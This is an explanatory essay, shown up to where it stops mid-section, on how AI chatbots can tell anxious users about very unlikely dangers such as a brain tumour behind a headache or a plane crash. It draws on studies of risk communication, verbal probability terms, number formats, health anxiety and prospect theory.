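# How AI Systems Should Tell Anxious Users About Very Unlikely Dangers

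## The question, the people who ask it and the terms

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot answer many questions from people who fear something that is very unlikely to be true. In a typical case, someone with an ordinary headache and no other symptoms asks at midnight whether it is a brain tumour. The true answer is "almost certainly not". A flat "no" would overstate what anyone can know, but dwelling on the small remaining chance may keep a frightened person awake until morning. Doctors, therapists and specialists in risk communication (the study of how to tell people about dangers) argued over versions of this problem long before chatbots existed, without settling it.

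Here, a *very small probability* is a chance of about 1 in 1,000 or less that the feared thing is true or will happen. An *anxious user* is a person, with or without a diagnosis, whose worry about a danger is large compared with its probability.

### How likely is the tumour?

The most useful figures come from general practice, where people usually take a headache first. Ozawa, Brennan and colleagues (2019), in *The usefulness of symptoms alone or combined for general practitioners*, used British GP records from 2000 to 2014 to compare 8,184 adults with a brain tumour and 28,110 patients of similar age and sex without one. They looked at the symptoms each group had reported in the preceding six months. Of the patients with a headache and no other neurological symptom, about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, had a tumour. The sample had a far higher proportion of tumour patients than a real surgery, so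 the team weighted the comparison group up to its true size before calculating the percentages. Booth, Summers and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier diagnosis of patients with brain tumour*, still give 0.1% for a new headache alone, but they take the number from older work, so it is not an independent check.

That 1 in 1,000 is a *base rate*, which is how often the feared thing occurs among people in the same situation. Here the rate depends heavily on what other symptoms the person has. Ozawa and colleagues found a tumour in 4.4% of patients who had a headache with weakness, and in 7.2%, about 1 in 14, of those who had a headache with confusion or trouble with memory or concentration. The lower figure applies to the person at midnight only because they have none of the warning signs. The main signs on Booth and colleagues' referral list are a first seizure in adult life, a neurological problem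 that is getting worse (weakness or numbness on one side, difficulty with speech, loss of part of the visual field), swelling at the back of the eye, and a change in thinking or personality. A history of cancer also strengthens the case for a scan.

People who look the matter up often find a different statistic, that headache is the most common first symptom of a brain tumour. Booth and colleagues put it at 23% of cases. This is true and alarming, but it measures how many people with tumours have headaches, and a worried person needs to know how many people with headaches have tumours. The two numbers differ widely because headaches are common and tumours are rare. Headache comes up in 4.4% of all primary-care consultations, according to *Verbal fluency as a quick and simple tool*, a study of how GPs might choose patients for scanning. A doctor in a practice of 10,000 patients can expect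 two or three new brain tumours a year.

### Three poor answers

If the chatbot tells 10,000 people with this headache, "No, you are fine," it will be wrong about roughly ten of them. Replying this way is *false reassurance*, which means telling someone they are safe with more certainty than the evidence allows. The chatbot also didn't ask about other symptoms, and whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 14 depends on the person's answers. Patients may not mention these symptoms unless asked. Booth and colleagues note that subtle problems with thinking often come before the headache, and that patients leave them out because they blame the headache or the worry. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites a study in which chatbots made this kind of mistake, suggesting that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's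 history.

A flat "no" doesn't reliably comfort people either. Clinicians at UT Southwestern, a Texas medical centre, point out in *Understanding illness anxiety disorder and the risks of Dr. ChatGPT* that doctors have dismissed some patients' symptoms before. Hearing that nothing is wrong may feel unsafe to these patients.

"The probability is 0.1%" is accurate, but the person cannot tell from it whose probability this is, what would change it, or what to do tonight. Most people have no feel for 0.1%, and a frightened person may take it as an expert's confirmation that the tumour is possible and spend the night worrying that they are the one in a thousand. A little context would help a lot, for instance that the UK threshold for an urgent scan is a 3% chance of cancer, which is thirty times higher. That comparison helps the person decide what to do, which they would otherwise have to judge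 alone, at midnight, while frightened.

The third poor answer is the most cautious. It lists tension, dehydration, poor sleep, migraine, high blood pressure and, in rare cases, a brain tumour as possible causes of headaches, then adds that this is not medical advice and that the person should consult a professional. All of this is true, but the person already knew that tumours can cause headaches, which is why they asked. A list without probabilities makes a tumour seem as likely as dehydration, and the referral is no immediate help because the professional is asleep. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, call part of this failure *abstention*, which means that a model gives no number although the question calls for one.

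### The same question about a flight

Another person, who is flying in the morning, asks whether the plane will crash. Here the AI has no symptoms to ask about, the feared event is in the future, and the chance of it is thousands of times smaller than in the previous case.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, both at MIT, calculated air passengers' risk of death per boarding. Barnett prefers this measure to deaths per mile or per flight hour because passengers holding a boarding pass want to know their odds of dying on that flight. For 2018 to 2022, they found one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. In the two safer of their three groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, the risk was about one in 80 million.

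IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, publishes more recent data using a slightly different measure, "fatality risk". It adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident (a crash that kills half of them counts as half) and divides the total by the number of flights. In 2025 the risk was 0.17 per million flights, or about 1 in 5.9 million. That was a bad year, and two accidents, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for more than three quarters of the deaths on board. The average for 2021 to 2025 was 0.12 per million, or about 1 in 8.3 million. These figures do not contradict Barnett's, because they cover different years and count flights, including cargo flights, rather than passengers.

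The risk of flying varies with the carrier's region, much as the risk from a headache varies with warning signs. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a five-year figure of 0.01 per million flights for European carriers and 1.83 for African ones, or roughly 1 in 100 million and 1 in 550,000. Even the higher risk is far below that of the headache.

### Two kinds of "not sure"

A speaker who is unsure whether something will happen may still know how likely it is. Someone about to spin a fair roulette wheel doesn't know whether 17 will come up but knows its exact probability. If the wheel is of an unknown make and the casino may be dishonest, they don't know the probability either.

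The second doubt exists for flights but hardly matters. IATA's yearly fatality risk fell from 0.22 per million in 2021 to 0.03 in 2023, then rose to 0.17 in 2025. The highest of these figures is about seven times the lowest, but it is still about 1 in 4.5 million, and no traveller has reason to behave differently at 0.22 than at 0.03.

The headache figure is less certain. Ozawa and colleagues cite one earlier study that put the risk at 0.09% and another that found 0.08% in patients under 50 and 0.28% in those over 50, so the risk may range from about 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 350 depending on age alone. Their own study left out meningiomas, a common and usually benign type of brain tumour, and covered only people who had gone to a doctor. The person at midnight may not have gone to one, and headaches that nobody takes to a doctor are presumably milder on average, which would make the true chance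 lower. The chatbot also has only the information the person has typed, though that may change. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets users in the United States connect their medical records, which might show a past cancer, for example.

Everyday phrases don't distinguish between the two doubts. When a chatbot adds "but I can't be certain", the phrase may refer to the fact that nobody has examined the patient, but a frightened reader is likely to take it as a remark about the tumour. An answer can easily separate the two by saying that the chance is about 1 in 1,000, that this estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, and that even then a tumour would be very unlikely.

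Whether to believe the estimate depends on the speaker's *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated speaker says "1 in 1,000" on 100,000 separate occasions, the feared thing is true on about 100 of them. A single conversation can't show whether the speaker was calibrated, and for chances this small even a few thousand conversations leave much doubt.

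### Who is asking

Many people ask chatbots about their health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health-policy research group, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI figures cited in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

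It is also realistic for the user to ask at midnight. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours. OpenAI counts clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, which is well under half the week, so this figure alone does not show that people ask more at night. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *How people use Copilot for Health*. They classified more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. About 11% were questions about symptoms, and that share rose in the evening and at night. About a third of the symptom questions concerned something new or unexpected, and one in seven concerned somebody else, such as a child or a parent.

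Most of these people have an ordinary worry, such as a new symptom or a flight in the morning, and a good answer would let them go to bed. For a smaller group, the worry is itself the illness. *Health anxiety* is a persistent fear of having or getting a serious illness, which normal medical findings do not relieve for long. The closest diagnosis, illness anxiety disorder, used to be called hypochondria. *Obsessive-compulsive disorder* (OCD) involves intrusive fears and repeated acts, such as checking or asking, that the person performs to relieve them. The clinicians at UT Southwestern consider illness anxiety disorder similar to OCD, and they think the main similarity is an *intolerance of uncertainty*, which means that the person finds any remaining doubt threatening, however small the probability. Learning that a risk is 1 in 13.7 million rather than 1 in 1,000 may bring such a person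 no relief, because the risk is still not zero.

Health anxiety and OCD each affect only a few percent of adults, far fewer than the quarter of Americans who ask chatbots about symptoms. So a chatbot that treated every late-night question as a sign of a disorder would usually be wrong. But the disorders still matter here, because people who have them ask much more often. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, the psychiatrist John Torous poses the case of a man in treatment for OCD and anxiety who spends several hours each night talking to a chatbot. One such person can have more conversations in a week than dozens of ordinary worriers have in a year.

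That man's questions differ from ordinary ones in their purpose. *Reassurance seeking* is asking again for confirmation that a feared thing is untrue, mainly to relieve distress rather than to learn something new. The wording may be identical to that of an ordinary question, and a chatbot often can't tell the two apart from a first message, though it has more evidence by the sixth time the person asks. The distinction matters because, as Torous warns, an answer that briefly calms a person with OCD can strengthen the urge to ask again.

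### Four views

There are serious arguments for four views of what the chatbot should do. The first is that it should state the number in a form people can grasp, because the person asked about a chance and has a right to judge it for themselves. The second is that it should give a plain verdict in words, such as "this is almost certainly not a tumour", because a good doctor would say that to a patient and a number draws attention to the exception. The third, based on arguments from therapists who treat OCD and health anxiety, is that it should decline to reassure, at least when the question has become a ritual, and help the person live with the doubt. The fourth is that it should give one full answer, with the verdict, the number and a plan for what would change them, and refer back to that answer when the person asks again.

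## The case for stating the number

Most researchers in risk communication think that someone who asks how likely a danger is should hear the number. In *Communicating Numeric Risk Information to Patients*, Peters, Han and Lee (2025) advise doctors to use numbers and not only words, spare patients mental effort, and explain what a figure means for the patient's decision. They also advise doctors to admit uncertainty and ask patients to explain the point back, so a figure such as "0.1%" is not enough by itself.

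One reason to state the number is that it lets users judge the risk for themselves. A *verbal probability term*, a word such as "rare" or "unlikely" used in place of a number, reflects the speaker's judgment of the chance. Schrager (2018), in *Five Ways to Communicate Risks So That Patients Understand*, warns doctors that "low risk" reflects their own perspective and that the patient may see it differently. One person may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk while another wants a scan, and neither is mistaken. People who don't understand the figures can also make choices that work against their own aims. In *How to better communicate medical numbers*, Schwitzer (2025) quotes an interview with Angie Fagerlin, who co-wrote a 2025 article on the subject in the journal *JAMA*. Fagerlin said that some cancer patients told her survival mattered most to them, then chose the treatment most likely to bring an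 earlier death.

According to Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (2025), Peters and her co-authors argue that patients who aren't given a number guess for themselves and often overestimate the danger. If that is right, a chatbot that leaves out "1 in 1,000" to protect a frightened person will often leave them believing the risk is higher than it is.

### What people take "rare" to mean

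Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested this in 2004 on 120 heart patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Some patients read that constipation was a "common" side effect and pancreatitis a "rare" one. The others read the equivalent numbers, such as 0.04% for pancreatitis. Patients who read "rare" estimated the chance of pancreatitis at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read the number, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*. For constipation, the average estimates were 34.2% among those who read "common" and 8.1% among those who read the number.

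The researchers took their pairs of words and numbers from the European Commission, which in 1998 gave five terms fixed meanings for use in medicine leaflets. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 English-language studies of how lay people understand such terms and pooled the estimates where possible. The table compares its results with the official meanings.

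| Term | Official meaning | Average lay estimate | Range of individual estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5–100% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 10–100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 0–90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 0–80% |
| Very rare | below 0.01% | not pooled | not pooled |

On average, readers take "rare" to mean a probability at least a hundred times too high, and they barely distinguish "common" from "very common". In two of the larger studies, with a combined 1,053 participants, about 70% of answers fell outside the official range.

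Even a reader who had memorized the bands would learn little from them about very small probabilities. A headache risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) counts as "uncommon", while a risk of 0.09%, which an earlier study found, counts as "rare". Any risk below 1 in 10,000, including that of any flight, counts as "very rare", so the same label covers both 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 80 million.

Other words are no clearer. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) mentions a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean 9.9%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared lay readings with the official guideline for American intelligence analysts. Participants put "almost no chance" higher than the guideline does and "almost certainly" lower. The guideline defines "almost certainly" as 95% to 99%, so even on the official reading, "this is almost certainly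 not a tumour" would leave at least a 1% chance of a tumour, ten times the real figure.

Büchter and colleagues also combined ten randomised trials that compared words with numbers in leaflets about side effects. For rare effects, people who read numbers estimated the risk about 10 percentage points lower than people who read words (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 15.6). They were also somewhat more satisfied with the leaflet and slightly more willing to take the drug.

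These trials are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The statin patients who read "0.04%" still answered 2.1% on average, about fifty times too high, so writing down a percentage seems to inflate people's estimates of small risks whatever they have read. The answer scale matters as well. Andreadis and colleagues describe a study of 262 women in follow-up for breast cancer who had to choose among options from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and 58% matched "rare" to 1 in 10,000, which is within the official band. In a survey of 1,003 English adults that Yang and colleagues summarise, only 5.8% thought a "rare" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them. Many people who would write "10%" on a form probably understand "rare" well enough to stop worrying about the side effect. The number is still the better guide, but "18% against 2%" overstates the word's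 effect on them.

Words can also understate a risk. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, describes earlier experiments in which people looked at a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". Most filled in a distance longer than any on the chart, as though "unlikely" meant "never". People can then lose trust in the speaker if the "unlikely" outcome happens. In the paper's own first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, or had a "20% likelihood" of doing so, or both, and then learned that it had gone further. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but least when the forecast used only the number and most when it used only the word. A 20% chance is two hundred times the risk that a headache is a tumour, so the result may not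 apply there. But a chatbot that answers enough headache questions will answer some from people who do have a tumour, and "1 in 1,000" is easier to defend to them afterwards than "unlikely".

Doctors know much of this and still prefer words. Andreadis and colleagues cite one survey in which about 35% of American obstetricians and gynaecologists routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests, and another in which family doctors used numbers or charts in 27% of conversations about heart risk. Jenkins and colleagues mention a general pattern behind this, which is that people like to be given numbers but like to use words when they inform others.

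### Ways of writing the same number

Once a chatbot has decided to give the figure, it has to choose among formats that are not equivalent. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project, is the fullest assessment of them. It draws on 466 findings from 161 articles published up to 2020 and grades the evidence for each comparison as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. Experts in this field often write together, so the agreement among these documents is less independent than it looks. Ancker and Brian Zikmund-Fisher worked on the Andreadis review too, and Zikmund-Fisher, Peters and Han all contributed to *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues).

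The table gives the headache and the flight in eight formats. The flight figure is Barnett's worldwide average.

| Format | Headache with no other symptoms | One flight |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.1% | 0.0000073% |
| Natural frequency | Of 1,000 people who see a GP with a headache like this, about 1 has a tumour | Of 13.7 million people who board a plane, 1 dies |
| 1 in X | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 13.7 million |
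| Fixed denominator | 1,000 in a million | 0.07 in a million |
| Positive framing | 999 of 1,000 do not have a tumour | More than 99.99999% arrive alive |
| Icon array | 1,000 small figures, 1 coloured | 13.7 million small figures, 1 coloured |
| Familiar comparison | Tossing ten heads in a row | Driving about six miles |
| Micromort | Does not apply | 0.07 micromorts |

**Percentages and natural frequencies.** Schrager thinks patients struggle with percentages below 1 and recommends "3 in 1,000" over "0.3%". The flight's percentage, with five zeros after the decimal point, would be even harder to understand. Ancker and colleagues cite one good experiment in which extra digits made a risk seem larger. Their companion paper, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), cites another in which each extra decimal place, up to three, made the figure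 harder to remember.

A *natural frequency*, in the everyday sense of the term, counts cases in a group of people. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining the risk of broken bones, calls this format consistently easier to understand than percentages. The graded evidence is mixed. In the first of their two papers, Ancker and colleagues found that people identified or remembered percentages better in some studies, did better with frequencies in others, and showed no difference in others. There is strong evidence that the choice of format does not change how large a risk seems. The better reason to use a natural frequency is that, unlike "0.1%" alone, it specifies the group, such as "people who see a GP with a headache and no other neurological symptom", so readers can check whether they belong to it.

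Most people would say the number aloud as "1 in X", the format with the best-documented drawback. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues weighed, people judged a risk larger or worried more when they read it as "1 in X" than in another format, usually a percentage or a rate such as "5 in 1,000". The other six showed no such effect. They rate this evidence as strong. In their review, only the "1 in X" format, anecdotes and framing have decent evidence of changing what people do or intend to do.

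The usual explanation is that readers identify with the single person. Schrager imagines a patient who finds a risk of "3 in 1,000" small but responds to "one in 300" with "Yes, but I am always that one." Anxious readers seem especially likely to react this way, though nobody has shown this.

Unfortunately, the headache risk of 1 in 1,000 is both a "1 in X" ratio and a rate with a round denominator. A chatbot can remove the lone "1" by writing "10 in 10,000", but this may trigger *denominator neglect*, the tendency to react to the number of victims and overlook the size of the group. In Kimihiko Yamagishi's experiments, people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review of earlier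 reviews, likewise reports that a ratio seems smaller in small numbers, such as 1 in 10, than in large ones, which is the reverse of the 1-in-X effect. Most of the newer experiments in Ancker and colleagues' review found that changing the denominator made no difference, so it is unclear whether "10 in 10,000" would calm an anxious user more than "1 in 1,000". For the flight, "73 in a billion" looks like a bad choice on any theory, because it makes the reader picture 73 deaths instead of one.

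Risks in the same answer should share a denominator. The first of Ancker and colleagues' papers gives moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match. A million is too large for headaches, but a thousand works well. About 1 in 1,000 people with a headache alone have a tumour, compared with 44 in 1,000 of those who also have weakness and 72 in 1,000 of those who also have confusion or trouble with memory. The British threshold for an urgent scan is 30 in 1,000, so readers can see which side of it they are on and which symptoms would move them across it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the same principle in their "fact boxes", small tables of a treatment's benefits and harms. *Risk Communication*, a guide from the European Health Psychology Society, reproduces one on breast screening and recommends absolute numbers for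 the same reason.

Positive framing gives the chance of escaping a bad outcome. "999 of 1,000 people with this headache do not have a tumour" contains the same information as "1 in 1,000 do". Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that people judge a bad outcome less probable when it is framed positively. Four of the eight relevant findings showed this effect, and two further findings showed no change in how people felt. The format has no drawback and probably helps a little. Giving both figures also keeps users from suspecting that the chatbot is hiding the risk.

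An *icon array* is a grid of small figures with the affected ones in colour. There is strong evidence that people judge a risk to be smaller when they see the whole grid than when they read a percentage or a rate. The grid should include the unaffected figures, because showing only the coloured ones makes the risk look larger. Adding a grid to a rate seems to have no effect, but adding one to a "1 in X" number may make the risk seem smaller, which is a reason to use one for the headache.

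A thousand figures fit on a screen. Showing the flight's risk would take 13,700 such screens, which might convey how small it is but is not practical. Icons also call for some caution with frightened readers. *Too Worried to Judge* found that people understood icons more easily than frequencies but that icons had a stronger emotional effect. In one finding from Ancker and colleagues' review, grids with larger denominators increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

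**Comparisons with other risks.** The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so an average flight carries about the same risk of death as six miles in a car, and a flight in Barnett's safer countries about the same as one mile. Such comparisons are popular with experts. Peters and Nadine Jennings recommend a version of them in a 2026 paper on helping patients choose. Alzheimer Europe's *Using numerical comparisons to help patients make choices* (2026) explains that they do so because an unfamiliar medical figure means little to a patient until something puts it in perspective. But Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding the chance of another event changes neither how large a risk seems nor how people feel about it. One popular chart, which places the risk among others on a scale where each step is ten times the last, made people more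 worried than a plain "1 in X".

Ronald Howard, a decision theorist at Stanford, defined the *micromort* as a one-in-a-million chance of death, and the British statistician David Spiegelhalter helped popularise it. The unit suits the flight, at 0.07 micromorts or less, because it replaces a string of zeros with a number people can compare with the risk of a car journey. It is less use for the headache, because it would measure the chance of dying of a tumour rather than the chance of having one. Ancker and colleagues do not include it in their list of number formats, so its appeal rests on convenience rather than graded evidence. A frightened flyer may also dislike a unit whose name refers to death.

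### What critics of numbers say

Many people find numbers hard. Schwitzer repeats a statistic from the *JAMA* article that only 34% of 4,637 American adults could do simple numerical tasks, such as finding the largest value in a list. That seems too low to be true, and the original finding may have been that 34% could do only such simple tasks. Even then, a third of adults would have trouble with "44 in 1,000".

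Defenders of numbers reply that using words instead doesn't solve the problem for people with weaker numerical skills. Wintle and colleagues found that these people also strayed further from the official meanings of the words. In the volcano experiment, the advantage of numbers did not depend on how numerate the reader was. Richter, Giroldi and colleagues (2025), in *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, asked six such people about their preferences in Dutch focus groups. Most preferred natural frequencies with icon arrays, and they wanted doctors to ask how much detail to give. They also said that risk figures can increase fear. With only six participants, these findings are suggestive at most. Asking first seems right in any case, since people who have a right to the number may also decline it, and a chatbot can ask as easily as a doctor can.

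Comparisons attract a different complaint, that they belittle the fear. It may be true that the drive to the airport is more dangerous than the flight, but saying so to a nervous flyer can sound like "your worry is silly". It also overlooks one reason people fear flying more, which is that they are not at the controls. EHPS notes that people give extra weight to risks they cannot control. In Richter and colleagues' focus groups, GPs liked comparisons with car accidents, but patients found them confusing. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* covers 198 leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment, none of which used such a comparison. Since the evidence also suggests that comparisons have little effect, the sensible concession is to drop most of them, including the drive to the airport, which shows only that some other activity is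 dangerous too. The ones worth keeping are those that bear on the decision, as the scan threshold does.

The more serious worry is the *nocebo effect*, in which expecting harm produces symptoms. Someone who reads that a tablet can cause nausea may feel sick because they read it. Yang and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which every participant took a placebo. The tablet was blamed for symptoms by 54.5% of those told the share of people affected by side effects, which is the usual wording, and by 39.2% of those given positively framed information. Vague words may be worse than numbers. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* compares eight studies, and in five of them descriptions such as "often" or "rarely" led people to expect more side effects than figures did.

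So the nocebo effect is a reason to choose the wording carefully and, on this evidence, to prefer numbers to words. The evidence doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. Everyone in the placebo trial learned about the side effects, and even in the group that did better, nearly four in ten people attributed symptoms to an inert tablet. A group that was told nothing might have reported fewer. The nocebo objection is strongest when a chatbot volunteers a rare harm that the person had not thought of, and much weaker when the person has already typed "brain tumour". It doesn't apply to dangers that expectation can't cause, such as plane crashes.

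It is unclear whether any of this applies to anxious users. Andreadis and colleagues list the participants in their 33 studies, and no sample consists of people with health anxiety, OCD or any other anxiety disorder. Many participants were students, and others were members of the public. Fourteen studies included patients, mostly responding to imaginary scenarios. The closest samples are 50 patients in a hospital chest-pain unit and 290 awaiting surgery, who had good reason to worry.

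One comparison in the list suggests that personal involvement changes what people want. Among women attending Australian cancer clinics, 50% of those who had not had breast cancer wanted their risk as a number alone and 18% wanted numbers with words. Among those who had had it, 19% wanted the number alone and 54% wanted both. But adding words may reduce the number's benefit. In a trial of 339 users of a cancer website, which Yang and colleagues also describe, adding the official word to a numerical range raised people's estimates for every side effect tested, significantly for four of them.

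The other gap in the evidence is that all ten trials Büchter and colleagues combined took their measurements shortly after people read the leaflet, with no later follow-up. Someone who lowers their estimate from 18% to 2% has understood the leaflet better, but the trials did not record whether that person slept any better that night.

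## The case for a plain verdict in words

Someone can know that a risk is 1 in 1,000 and feel no calmer. People who favour a plain verdict think this is unsurprising, because a tiny risk doesn't feel tiny to someone who is afraid of it. They want the chatbot to work out what the number means and tell the user that instead, as a good doctor might: "This is not a tumour headache, and I would not act on that fear."

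A plain verdict gives readers the conclusion. A word like "rare" describes the size of a risk, so readers have to turn it into a probability and then turn the probability into a conclusion. Most readers go wrong at the first step, which a verdict lets them skip, so the evidence against words like "rare" doesn't settle whether to use a verdict.

### Some risk or no risk

The main theoretical support comes from *fuzzy-trace theory*, which the psychologist Valerie Reyna developed with Charles Brainerd. The theory holds that someone who reads "0.1%" stores both the exact figure (the "verbatim" representation) and its bottom-line meaning (the *gist*) in parallel. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* (Reyna, Edelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that people prefer to decide on the gist, and often on the crudest one available. The crudest gist sorts outcomes into categories, such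 as something or nothing. A finer one ranks them as more or less, and people turn to exact quantities last.

According to *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, zero and non-zero outcomes differ in kind, as the absence and presence of a category. At the crudest level, then, "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 13.7 million" both mean "some risk", while the frightened person is hoping for "no risk". A smaller number doesn't help until the reader interprets it as "essentially none", and a verdict gives them that interpretation.

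Some of the best evidence that "none" has this power comes from a classic puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four problems of this type. With the usual wording, participants chose the gamble 24% of the time when the options described lives or property saved, and 48% of the time when they described losses. Other versions mentioned only the "none" half of the gamble. Participants then chose the gamble 11% of the time when they read only about the chance that none would be saved, and 82% of the time when they read only about the chance that none would die, although the odds were the same.

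The same experiment shows that categories don't fully explain people's choices. When both options were spelled out in full, fuzzy-trace theory predicted no gap between the frames, but 25% chose the gamble in one frame and 35% in the other. DeKay concludes that such theories need to become less categorical and more a matter of degree. That conclusion is compatible with the case for a verdict, which depends on people treating "almost none" as close to "none".

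Reyna and colleagues tested the theory on a real decision by asking 722 students and 185 other adults about the flu vaccine. Participants rated its overall risk to them as none, low, medium or high, and estimated the chance of specific harms from 0% to 100%. On average, they called the risk "low" but put the harms at 16% to 18%, answers that are hard to reconcile if the percentages are taken literally. The one-word rating helped predict whether students intended to get vaccinated and whether they had. The percentages predicted little in either group after the researchers allowed for other factors. But perceived benefits mattered much more than perceived risks, and the study is mainly correlational. It suggests that people act on a gist, but does not show that they will adopt one that a chatbot gives them.

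Readers who are given only a number form their own verdict on what it means. *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening information leaflet* lists emotional state among the things that shape the gist a person takes from information. A calm reader may take "0.1%" to mean "nothing to worry about", while a frightened one may take it to mean "it could be me". *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* makes a similar point that users may not understand computer output if they get only the literal result.

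A clear gist can also be wrong. Reyna and colleagues give the example of "I feel fine now, so it is unnecessary to get the flu vaccine", which overlooks that the vaccine is meant to prevent future illness. "It's only a headache" would be the same kind of mistake if the person had also become confused.

### How much weight a tiny chance gets

Prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, puts figures on the idea that small chances loom large. In their 1992 version, people multiply the value of an outcome by a *decision weight* instead of by its probability. For losses the weight is

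w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For the headache, p is 0.001. Then p^0.69 is 0.00851 and (1 − p)^0.69 is 0.99931, which add up to 1.00782. Raising that sum to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.01136, and dividing 0.00851 by 1.01136 gives a weight of about 0.0084. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Probability | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4 |
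| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 17 |
| 1 in 13.7 million | 0.000012 | about 160 |

So we would expect people to treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss as if it were about 1 in 120. Making the risk ten times smaller makes its weight only about five times smaller, so smaller numbers bring less relief than they should. Going from 1 in 1,000 to zero takes 0.0084 off the weight, while going from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes off only 0.0051. A frightened person who asks for a "no" is roughly asking for that extra value of certainty.

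Kahneman and Tversky inferred these weights from choices about money, so the weights don't measure worry. They don't measure belief either, since a person can correctly state that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and still choose as though it were 1 in 120. Even the inflated weights are small. The weight for the flight is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 84,000, which would worry almost no one if the number were all that mattered, so overweighting alone cannot explain a fear of flying.

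The formula is also less reliable for very small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky fitted it to the answers of 25 graduate students about gambles with probabilities from 1% to 99%, so every row of the table after the first is an extrapolation. Their 1979 paper had warned that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them. A smooth curve averages those two reactions, so the weight of 0.0084 may be accurate for very few people.

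People can underweight rare events, particularly when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2024), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, found that this underweighting shrinks when the rare event is also extreme. Most adults have had many headaches and no brain tumours, which may be why few ask whether a headache is a sign of one. Someone who does ask has probably stopped relying on that experience.

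Worry may follow entirely different rules from choice. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it. One old experiment measured heart rate, which is closer to dread than any decision weight is. People waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%.

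### When the outcome is frightening

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern *probability neglect* in 2002. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee ran the best-known experiments behind the idea, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the same increase in probability raised the median only from $7 to $10.

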